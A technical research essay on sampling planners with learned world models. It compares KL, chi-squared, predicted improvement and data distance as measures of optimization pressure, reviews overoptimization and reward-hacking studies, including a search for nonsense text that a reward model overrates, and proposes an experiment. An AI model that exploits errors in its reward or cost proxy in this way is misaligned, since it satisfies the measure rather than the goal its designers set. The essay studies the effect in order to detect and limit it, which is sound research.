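Papers often use "long horizon" for a distant goal, even when the plans are short. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three sets of LeWorldModel weights on TwoRoom with goals 25 or 100 time steps ahead, using the same CEM settings throughout. Every plan covered the usual 25 steps and was executed in full, so a 50-step limit allowed two plans and a 150-step limit allowed six. The prediction error is again relative to assuming that nothing moves, and the other columns give success over 50 episodes.

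| Weights | One-step prediction error | Goal at 25, limit 50 | Goal at 100, limit 50 | Goal at 100, limit 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The corrected reproduction fell from 94% to 20% with the planner's settings unchanged. Allowing three times as many plans per episode added 26 percentage points for the early reproduction but only 2 and 6 for the others, so the extra plans helped mainly where the agent was already heading the right way. Each set of weights comes from one training run, and the early reproduction also uses one previous image where the others use three.

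In the follow-up, Singh traces the failures to the cost function. In an arena roughly 192 units across, latent distance stops rising about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond about 120. Replacing latent distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal, while keeping the same model and search, raised the corrected reproduction's success on distant goals from 26% to 98%.

*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) blames compounding prediction error instead. Its world model, which can predict over a variable number of steps, raised success from 36% to 68% on TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, although the paper reports the best of three planners for each setting. Singh's result is the stronger evidence about the corrected reproduction, because changing only the cost was enough. Prediction error probably matters more for the original release, where the learned estimate reached only 34%,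 while a simpler cost based on decoded positions, which tolerates inaccurate predictions better, reached 70%.

### Where horizon belongs on the plot

A comparison of planners should fix the horizon, the number of time steps per action, the replanning interval and the distance to the goal. A study of the horizon itself needs a separate panel for each value, all using the same world model. Each panel should mark the predicted and true cost of a random reference plan, since in the ball example that starting point moved from 30 to 45 before any search.

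A plot of cost against KL should use KL per plan if the cost is for executing one plan. If the cost is for a whole episode with replanning, the plot should report both the KL per plan and the total KL over executed actions, because two agents with the same KL per plan can differ fiftyfold in how many times they act on a plan.

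## Does equal KL mean equal pressure?

Two planners with the same KL divergence from the same reference distribution can favour quite different plans. How much that matters depends on which plans have inaccurate predicted costs.

### The case for KL

KL measures best-of-N, CEM and MPPI in the same unit, whatever the units of cost or action. Other divergences share these properties, but KL also adds across independent coordinates. If a planner shifts 50 independent coordinates by half a standard deviation each, every coordinate contributes 0.125 nats, and the total for the plan is 6.25 nats. The chi-squared divergence for the same shift is 0.28 for each coordinate but about 268,000 for the whole plan, because it does not add in this way.

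The tilted distribution also achieves any given predicted improvement with the smallest KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* bounds how far other good planners can be from it. If a planner stays within a KL budget and its expected predicted cost is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest that the budget allows, its output distribution is at most $\epsilon/\lambda$ nats from the tilted distribution that uses the whole budget, where $\lambda$ is that distribution's temperature. Two planners that both come close to the lowest predicted cost for the same budget therefore favour nearly the same plans, and their true costs should also be close.

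This is the best argument for treating equal KL as equal pressure, but it applies only to efficient planners. With normally distributed costs, best-of-16 is 0.29 nats from the tilted distribution with the same KL. A random draw from the best tenth of plans is 0.84 nats from the tilted distribution that matches its KL, so the two could behave quite differently.

### CEM and MPPI as one update

Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, give another reason to expect a common scale. They show that CEM and MPPI are the same update with different utilities. A utility $U$ turns a plan's predicted cost $C$ into a score between 0 and 1, and the planner adjusts its proposal $\pi_\theta$ to lower the loss

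$$\ell(\theta) = -\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[U(C)].$$

It does so by mirror descent, a form of gradient descent in which the designer chooses how to penalize the size of each step. With gradient $g$ and step size $\gamma$, the new parameters minimize

$$\gamma\,\langle g, \theta\rangle + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

For a Gaussian proposal, the new mean is $1-\gamma$ times the old mean plus $\gamma$ times the utility-weighted average of the plans. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives CEM if the utility is 1 for plans whose cost is at most that of the worst elite and 0 for the rest. It gives MPPI if the utility is $e^{-C/\lambda}$ and the planner keeps the covariance fixed.

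The shared loss measures pressure in nats for CEM but not for MPPI. For CEM, the loss before the update equals $-\ln\rho$, which is the KL of elite selection. For MPPI, it equals the KL of the tilted distribution plus that distribution's expected cost divided by $\lambda$.

The shared penalty also differs from the KL on the horizontal axis. It takes the old proposal as its first argument and covers only the latest update. In the earlier one-coordinate example, where CEM kept the best tenth and refitted the width, the penalty is 10.7 nats and the KL from the reference is 2.0 nats. The two are equal for MPPI's first update from the reference because the width stays fixed.

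The step size also changes how far the mean moves for the same weights. Wagener and colleagues drove a fifth-scale car with MPPI's exponential weights and only 64 samples. At a target speed of 11 metres per second and a step size of 1, laps averaged 31.05 seconds, and the car often wobbled, turned around once and crashed in one trial. At a step size of 0.6, laps averaged 30.30 seconds and the car drove smoothly. For the same weights, the KL of the weights would rate both steps as equal pressure, but the smaller step has 36% of the mean-shift KL. Wagener and colleagues credit the smaller step's success to less noise from the small batch.

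### Four planners at nearly equal improvement

If a plan is a single coordinate $z$ with a standard normal reference distribution, and its predicted cost is $-z$, four planners can reach almost the same predicted improvement, about 1.76 standard deviations.

| Planner | Predicted improvement | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, λ = 0.57 | 1.755 | 1.54 | 20.8 | unbounded |
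| Best-of-16 | 1.766 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 16 |
| CEM, one refit to the best tenth | 1.755 | 2.01 | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| Random draw from the best tenth | 1.755 | 2.30 | 9.0 | 10 |

All three measures start from the density ratio $w = q/p$, which says how many times as likely the planner has made a plan:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln w], \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_q[w] - 1, \qquad \text{largest ratio} = \max w.$$

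For a mean shift of $\delta$, the chi-squared divergence is $e^{\delta^2}-1$. For best-of-N it is $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$, and for a random draw from the best fraction $\rho$ it is $1/\rho - 1$.

KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a plan the planner has made 100 times as likely counts only twice as much as one it has made ten times as likely. The tilted distribution can therefore have very large density ratios without a correspondingly large KL. Its ratio grows exponentially with $z$ and is about 100 at $z = 3.5$. Only 4% of its draws lie beyond that point, but they contribute half of the average density ratio, which determines its chi-squared divergence.

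Best-of-16 has the lowest chi-squared divergence of the four. At an improvement of 1.755, no planner could go below about 6.9, and reaching that minimum requires a density ratio that is zero up to a cutoff and then rises linearly. The largest density ratio depends only on the most favoured plan. It is lowest for a random draw from the best tenth, which, like a quantilizer, gives equal weight to every plan it keeps. A different planner is therefore the gentlest under each measure.

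The differences in KL also depend on how the costs are spread. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of best-of-N that draws $N$ from a Poisson distribution. When reference scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats. Ordinary best-of-16 is also close on evenly spread costs, with 1.835 nats against 1.833 for the tilted distribution, but on normally distributed costs it exceeds the tilted distribution by nearly 0.3 nats. If an engineer fits a conversion factor between planners on one task, it may therefore fail on the next.

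### Errors that never make the curve turn

Suppose the true costs of reference plans are normally distributed with variance $\tau^2$, and each predicted cost adds an independent normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. Among plans with the same predicted cost, the average true cost is then a straight-line function of that predicted cost. For any planner that picks one of its scored plans using only predicted costs,

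$$\text{true improvement} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \times \text{predicted improvement}.$$

Best-of-16, the tilted distribution and the draw from the best tenth all get half their predicted improvement if the errors vary as much as the true costs. They all fall on one straight line when true cost is plotted against predicted improvement, but follow separate curves when it is plotted against KL. True cost doesn't start rising with KL on any of these curves.

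Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a broader result for threshold selection, which keeps every option whose proxy score exceeds a cutoff. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and has a tail that falls faster than any exponential, raising the cutoff raises the expected true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

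This result requires the error to be independent of the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for options with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It has light tails and averages zero at every true value. But the average true value of the selected options falls from 0.74 at 1 nat of selection to 0.57 at 2 nats and 0.34 at 3 nats, because a high score increasingly comes from a lucky error on a mediocre option. Kwa and colleagues say the average approaches zero as selection increases. It actually approaches one, because selection still favours the better options within the mediocre group, but with independent light-tailed error it would grow without limit.

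Errors that depend on the option probably explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found in language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. With light tails and independent errors, the true quality of the answers should not have declined, so they suspect that high-error answers also tend to be bad.

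### Heavy tails and small KL

KL can be a poor measure of optimization pressure when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential, which makes extreme values less rare. They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, then for any target average score and any KL above zero, some distribution reaches that score without exceeding that KL.

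The construction leaves most of the reference distribution alone and gives a little extra probability to its extreme tail. For example, suppose a random plan's predicted saving exceeds $s$ with probability $1/s^3$, for $s$ above 1. With probability $1/t$, the planner chooses a plan with a predicted saving above $t$, and otherwise it draws from the rest of the reference distribution.

| t | Predicted improvement | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest density ratio |
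|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.082 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.013 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.0017 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

The predicted improvement equals the average saving of a random plan. If the huge savings are all errors, the true cost hardly improves. KL falls toward zero as the chosen plans become more extreme, while chi-squared and the largest ratio rise.

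None of the standard samplers produces such a distribution, however. Best-of-N and elite selection both limit the density ratio. For threshold selection with independent heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected true value eventually returns to the reference average as the cutoff rises, but the KL also becomes large. MPPI's ideal target does not exist for heavy-tailed savings, because its normalizing constant is infinite at every temperature. With the power-law tail above, MPPI would put nearly all the weight in a large batch on the largest saving and so behave like best-of-N. The danger is greater for a learned policy that trains directly on predicted cost under a KL cap, because training can move a little probability into the tail, which greatly lowers predicted cost but adds little KL.

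A squared latent distance also cannot fall below zero, so its savings are bounded, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. The true cost can still turn upward, as in the invented example with one flawed plan per thousand, where costs are bounded and the true cost doubles.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for nonsense text that their larger reward model would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL, while raising the average score by only 0.026. That exploit would be easy to detect by measuring KL. They could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, so better exploits may exist.

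### Where the turn falls on each axis

For world models, errors that grow away from the training data are more plausible than heavy tails. In the one-coordinate example, suppose the data cluster around $z = 0$ and the true cost is $-z + 0.2z^2$, while the predicted cost is still $-z$. Tilting the reference by $\delta$ gives a true improvement of $\delta - 0.2\delta^2$. Since $\delta = \sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, this is

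$$\sqrt{2}\,d - 0.4\,d^2, \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

which has the same form as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n.

The table compares where the true cost starts to rise for this error and for the case with one flawed plan per thousand. The last column is Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the planner's choices.

| Error | Planner | KL (nats) | Predicted improvement | Yudkowsky's measure (nats) |
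|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with distance | Tilted distribution | 3.1 | 2.50 | 5.5 |
| Grows with distance | Best-of-N | 3.8 | 2.56 | 5.3 |
| Grows with distance | Draw from the elites | 4.2 | 2.54 | 5.3 |
| One flawed plan in 1,000 | Tilted distribution | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| One flawed plan in 1,000 | Best-of-N | 2.1 | 0.47 | 3.6 |
| One flawed plan in 1,000 | Draw from the elites | 2.8 | 0.48 | 3.8 |

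The turning points for the smooth error differ by about a third in KL but by only 2% in predicted improvement. The turning points for the flawed plans differ about eightfold in KL and twofold in predicted improvement. Yudkowsky's measure performs about as well as predicted improvement in both cases, and it isn't expressed in units of cost.

These are invented errors on simple cost distributions. The experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues gave only mixed support for using predicted improvement. Predicted improvement also includes the errors the plot is meant to show. A planner that finds one plan whose cost is badly underestimated is plotted far to the right, even if it found that plan with little selection.

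The choice of axis does not affect whether the true reward curve turns, as long as the axis value rises with the planner's setting. Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, the curve under best-of-n turns at most once. That is too broad, because the curve can turn several times if good and bad outputs alternate along the proxy ranking. The claim does hold if the average true reward rises and then falls along the ranking, as it does in most accounts of overoptimization.

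### Chi-squared on visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for changing both the divergence and the thing it compares. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits. Let $r$ be that correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Then

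$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the states and actions that the new policy visits with those that the base policy visits. The reasoning is short. The proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new distribution can change the average of an error of unit variance by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

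For a planner that makes a single decision, the reference distribution can be used as the base policy. With a correlation of $r = 0.9$ and the values in the four-planner table above, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66 for best-of-16 and 0.50 for a draw from the best tenth. For the tilted distribution, the bound is −0.26, so it doesn't guarantee a gain. These are worst cases over all errors with that correlation. If the errors were independent and normal, all three planners would gain about 1.6.

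Laidlaw and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies with each kind of penalty. The table shows the policies' median true reward over five seeds in four simulated tasks, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
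| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

Switching the penalty from actions to visited states and actions helped on every task, and helped enormously on glucose control. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld. When the penalty covered states without actions, KL did better than chi-squared on the traffic and pandemic tasks. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer would not know in advance.

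In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This is a good objection to averaging KL over individual actions, but a weaker one to using the total KL over an episode, because the small differences add up in the total. The total is also at least as large as the KL between the distributions of states that the two policies visit at any given time. However, it can overstate the pressure in a long episode, because it keeps growing even if the visited states stay ordinary.

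A divergence over visited states is also harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's, and estimated the density ratio from its output. Estimating the divergence from a planner's logs would require a similar network and enough data from both policies to train it.

### Distance from the training data

A related chi-squared distance appears when the reference is the training data. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* introduces CURE, a method that decides whether a world model is reliable enough for planning and what to do if it isn't. Its basis is a bound on regret, the utility that a planner $\pi$ loses by not taking the best action $a^*$ in each scene $x$:

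$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_\pi\rVert + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u(x,a^*) - \hat u_\pi(x)\big].$$

Here $\alpha_\pi$ is the density ratio between the planner and the behaviour policy that produced the training data, and $\pi^*$ always takes the best action. The bars denote a root-mean-square over the training data. The factor $\varepsilon$ is the model's error in predicting utility, minus its average over the available actions in each scene. The last term is the predicted utility the planner gives up.

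Comparing the planner with the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ instead of the best action gives, by the same proof,

$$\text{true gain over } \pi_b \ge \text{predicted gain} - \varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)}.$$

This has almost the same structure as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. However, CURE's exponentially tilted planner keeps KL divergence low, while the bound penalizes chi-squared divergence.

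Nobody knows the best action in advance, so CURE compares the planner with each fixed action. The certificate for each action is the planner's predicted advantage over that action, minus the model error times the density-ratio distance. The model passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every action.

In a simulated tabletop pushing task, the certificate for individual decisions had a rank correlation of −0.67 with regret (95% interval −0.69 to −0.65). On a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1, the 22% of decisions that passed had a regret of 0.06, and the rest had 0.38. Selecting the same share of decisions by a standard measure of video quality instead gave a regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the others. These results support the certificate as a whole, but they don't show how much the density-ratio distance contributed or whether KL would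 have worked as well.

The tests with more candidates are more relevant to pressure. Scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 adds about two nats of KL under best-of-N. When 5% of the training clips departed from the default action, this reduced the standard world model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. Whether the extra selection helped depended on the amount of relevant training data, which a plot of only KL from the planner's starting distribution would not show.

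But distance from the data is a poor guide by itself. The behaviour policy is at distance zero, yet its regret, averaged over four tasks, was 0.96 to 0.99 at every level of data coverage, hardly better than choosing at random. The test scenes needed actions that it rarely took. At the lowest coverage, collecting 300 new clips where the data were thin reduced regret on the pushing task from 0.73 to 0.29. Collecting the clips with the KL-regularized planner, which stays close to the old data, reduced it only to 0.41.

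## An experiment that could choose between the axes

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that plots a sampling planner's true cost against KL or any other divergence. The closest study plots true cost against the number of planning rounds. It found a clear upturn in true cost, but did not test whether any axis brings different planners onto the same curve.

### True cost after every round

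Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM once per problem and executed its current plan after every round. On Wall with DINO-WM, they used 148 start-goal pairs, with 300 plans and 30 elites per round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The median predicted cost kept falling over the 30 rounds, while the real-outcome cost rose after round 11. No other sweep of a sampling planner has such a clear upturn.

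With LeWorldModel, success fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on the cube task and from a peak of 80% to 77% on the two-room task. These drops amount to about eight and six of the 200 problems per task, and each peak is the best of 30 rounds, so chance could explain both drops.

Tian and colleagues summarize each planner by its adversarial rate. This is the share of problems that the final plan fails, out of those that the planner's current plan solved after at least one round. For CEM on Wall, the rate is 64 of 122, or 52%. It overstates the harm from extra rounds, because plans also flip between success and failure for other reasons. Even after round 11, the best single round, CEM solved only about 83 of the 122. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the rate ranged from 0% to 68%.

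Two further results limit what any axis could achieve. On Wall, doubling the rounds lowered success from 39% to 28%, while tripling the samples per round gave 45%, which was not a significant change. The planner scored 18,000 plans with doubled rounds and 27,000 with tripled samples, so the number of scored plans does not predict the outcome. Tian and colleagues also added a penalty to the cost. A small network estimates the sum of each block of five actions from the predicted states, and the penalty grows when this estimate disagrees with the planned actions. With the penalty, success after the same 30 rounds was 76%. A safe limit on optimization pressure would therefore apply only to one combination of world model and cost.

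Within one run, every quantity that rises each round has its turn at round 11, so a single curve cannot show which axis is better. Tian and colleagues also ran MPPI on the same Wall problems. If researchers had the means, widths and weights from every round of both planners, they could make a first comparison of the axes without running new searches.

### Tasks and settings

Wall with DINO-WM is a good first task because the true cost is known to turn upward there, but it is biased in favour of KL. In the Wall training data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions, and the model learned to underestimate movement by half. In the plans that fail, this error has led the planner to choose actions that are too large. Mean-shift KL rises with the size of the actions, so on Wall it directly measures this failure.

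The cube task is a necessary second test because only 3% of CEM's actions there leave the range of the training data. Locating a turn on this task will require many more than 200 problems. PointMaze with DINO-WM can serve as a task without a turn, because CEM's final plans there solved every problem that its earlier plans had solved.

The planners' KL ranges also overlap more when plans have fewer coordinates. With 50 coordinates per plan, refitting noise alone would put CEM about 18 nats from the reference by round 11, and best-of-N would need more than 100 million draws to reach the same distance. Holding each command for five time steps cuts a Wall plan to 10 coordinates and the noise's contribution to under 4 nats.

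For each task, the experiment would run as follows:

1. Fix the world model, cost, horizon, start states and goals. Check that the simulator gives the same outcome when it executes the same plan twice from the same state.
2. Start every planner from the same zero-mean Gaussian, with no warm start and the same action limits.
3. For best-of-N, draw 10,000 plans and choose from random subsets of 1 to 10,000.
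4. For CEM, cross 100, 300 and 1,000 samples per round with elite fractions of 5%, 10% and 30%.
5. For MPPI, cross the same sample sizes with temperatures of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 times the standard deviation of the reference plans' predicted costs.
6. Run CEM and MPPI for 30 rounds. After each round, score the plan that the planner would return, then reset the simulator and execute it.

This takes about 346,000 passes through the world model per problem and random seed, as many as 38 standard CEM searches.

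The true cost should come from the task, not from the latent distance. Zhang and Li take the distance measured by the task's success test and divide it by the success threshold, so a plan succeeds when its cost is below 1. The experiment should also log the real-outcome cost.

The same logs supply the number of scored plans, the number of rounds, the summed strictness of selection, the predicted improvement, Yudkowsky's measure and KL, estimated by the method that suits each planner. Data distance needs a separate density model of the training data. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) uses the negative log density of each state-action pair and judges a trajectory by its least familiar step. Checking only the next step is not enough, because a familiar action can lead to a state from which every further action is unfamiliar.

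*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that optimization can lead away from the training data, but Tian and colleagues' results are discouraging for data distance as an axis. They tried to separate failing plans from successful ones by how unfamiliar the predicted final state was. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on the cube task. Measures based on the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, scoring up to 0.63. Ordering settings along an axis is easier than classifying individual plans, though, because it only requires averages over many problems.

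### Scoring the axes

Let $y_i$ be the average true cost at setting $i$, divided by the average for random reference plans, and let $x_i$ be that setting's value on the axis. Each round of a CEM or MPPI run counts as a setting. For each planner $p$, fit a smooth curve $f_{-p}$ to the other two planners, giving both the same total weight. The transfer error is

$$E_p = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i\in p}\big(y_i - f_{-p}(x_i)\big)^2},$$

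where $n_p$ is the number of settings for planner $p$. The average of $E_p$ over the three planners says how nearly their curves coincide. Fitting to the ranks of $x_i$ makes the result the same for $N$ as for $\ln N$. Beyond the range of the two fitted planners, the curve stays at its last value, so an axis that puts the planners in separate ranges does not escape the test.

Two benchmarks make $E_p$ interpretable. The first is the error of a horizontal line, which uses no axis. The second is the error of a curve fitted to planner $p$'s other runs, which is the error that remains when no transfer between planners is needed. An axis that cannot put nine CEM runs on one curve is unlikely to do so for runs from three planners.

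The turning-point test asks what would happen if an engineer stopped planner $p$ at the value $x^*$ where $f_{-p}$ is lowest. The stopping loss is

$$L_p = \frac{y_p(x^*) - y_p^{\min}}{y_p^{\mathrm{end}} - y_p^{\min}},$$

where $y_p^{\min}$ is the lowest true cost on the planner's own curve and $y_p^{\mathrm{end}}$ is the cost after the full search. A loss of 0 means a perfect stop, and 1 means that stopping was no better than running to the end. Measuring the loss in true cost allows a comparison between axes in nats and axes in rounds.

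Tian and colleagues tried early stopping within CEM, using separate problems to choose the stopping round. With failure rate as the cost, their stopping loss was 0 on Wall and the cube task and 1 on the two-room task. The number of rounds can therefore carry over from one set of problems to another, but nobody has tested whether any axis carries over between planners. On a task without a turn, $L_p$ is undefined, and the useful figure is how much stopping unnecessarily raises the true cost.

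The bootstrap should resample problems, each defined by one start and goal, because all the plans executed on a problem share its difficulty and its model errors. Each bootstrap sample draws problems with replacement, keeps all the settings and seeds for each drawn problem, refits the curves and recomputes the difference in error between two axes. If several problems come from one recorded trajectory, the bootstrap should resample trajectories instead. Conclusions about world models in general would also need several independently trained models.

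A lucky batch of samples lowers both the predicted and true cost of the same plan, which makes predicted improvement look like a better axis than it is. Taking $x_i$ from one random seed and $y_i$ from another removes that advantage.

### Controls

The first control replaces the learned predictor with the true simulator. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this control for LeWorldModel, with the encoder, latent distance and usual CEM budget unchanged. Over 600 episodes per task, success with the simulator fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on the two-room task and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on the cube task. In 86 of the 87 two-room episodes and 127 of the 139 cube episodes that failed with the simulator, none of the logged candidates at either planning step reached the goal. When some candidates did reach it, the latent distance ranked one of them first at least 95.6% of the time.

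Gao, Han and colleagues conclude that the search was the bottleneck. The result rules out prediction error as the main cause on the two-room task. But we would also expect a population without a successful plan if the latent distance had led CEM away from the goal in earlier rounds. On the same task, Singh found that squared latent distance is about 4% lower for two positions on opposite sides of the wall than for two equally distant positions in one room. However, starting CEM from a retrieved demonstration raised success with the learned predictor to 98.2% and 88.3%, which supports the search explanation.

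Settling this requires another run that uses both the true simulator and the true cost. Any failures that disappear come from the latent distance, and the rest must come from the search or from averaging good plans into a bad one. Scoring a plan known to succeed, as Jia and colleagues do, checks the same thing for each problem. Tian and colleagues' method supplies such a plan without extra work whenever an early round succeeds and the final one fails. They could compare the two plans in 61 such cases on Wall and 21 on the cube task, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in all of them.

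Repeating the experiment with a deliberately degraded model, such as one with rounded weights, tests whether it can detect a change in the turning point. On Wall, the released model can serve as the degraded one, because fine-tuning it on corrected positions raised CEM's final success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. The turning point should come later with the fine-tuned model, or disappear.

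Comparing the planner with random selection at the same KL divergence tests whether selecting plans by predicted cost matters. The simplest version shifts the mean of the reference distribution in a random direction, by as many reference standard deviations as the planner moved it. If the gap between predicted and real-outcome cost is just as large after the random shift, the gap comes from the distance moved and not from selecting plans whose costs are underestimated. Using CEM with shuffled costs as the random control also includes the noise from refitting.

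A planner can also select strongly for the wrong goal. When Zhang and Li ranked the final candidates by how close their real outcomes came to the previous episode's goal, the top candidate was no better than a random pick on three of four tasks. On other sets of candidates, the same ranking still beat a random pick, so the latent distance partly rewards things unrelated to the goal. Running the planners with swapped goals would measure how much the true cost falls for reasons unrelated to the goal.

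### What would count as a win

A fair rule, fixed before the main runs, is to choose the axis with the lowest transfer error on both Wall and the cube task, provided the 95% intervals for its differences from every other axis exclude zero. Its stopping loss should also be well below 1 for all three planners.

- **KL** wins if it meets this rule and random moves at the same KL produce a smaller gap between predicted and real-outcome cost. If the gap is equally large, KL is a useful warning of model error but a poor measure of selection.
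- **Predicted improvement** wins if the curves coincide on it but separate on KL, even when the two costs come from different seeds. A win only with the corrected Wall model would mean that it works when the predictions are already good.
- **Data distance** needs an additional run in which all planners start from smoother noise, closer to the recorded actions. It wins if it meets the rule and the turn stays at the same data distance under both kinds of noise.
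- **No common axis** is the right conclusion if each planner has a tidy curve of its own but every axis has a transfer error close to that of the horizontal line. Different winners on the two tasks would mean the same for practical purposes.

### What to report when sweeping one setting

Most papers will not run this experiment. Li and colleagues varied only the number of CEM rounds in their main tests, and Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, compared CEM and MPPI at one budget of 9,000 plans each. A few extra entries in the logs would let others place such results on a common plot:

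- The reference distribution, and every setting held fixed, including the number of elites, any minimum width, action limits, warm start, horizon and time steps per action.
- The proposal's mean and widths after each round and, for MPPI, the effective sample size and the temperature divided by the spread of predicted costs.
- Which plan the agent executed: the mean, the cheapest candidate or a random draw. For MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM, Tian and colleagues measured 60% success for the mean and 56% for a sampled plan.
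- The predicted and true cost of that plan, of a random reference plan and of doing nothing. On Sommer and Schilling's cube task, doing nothing succeeded 56% of the time at the shorter goal distance, and MPPI with LeWorldModel 56.7%.
- Results for at least four values of the setting, with one or more beyond the default.
- Outcomes for each problem, so that readers can count the problems gained and lost between settings.
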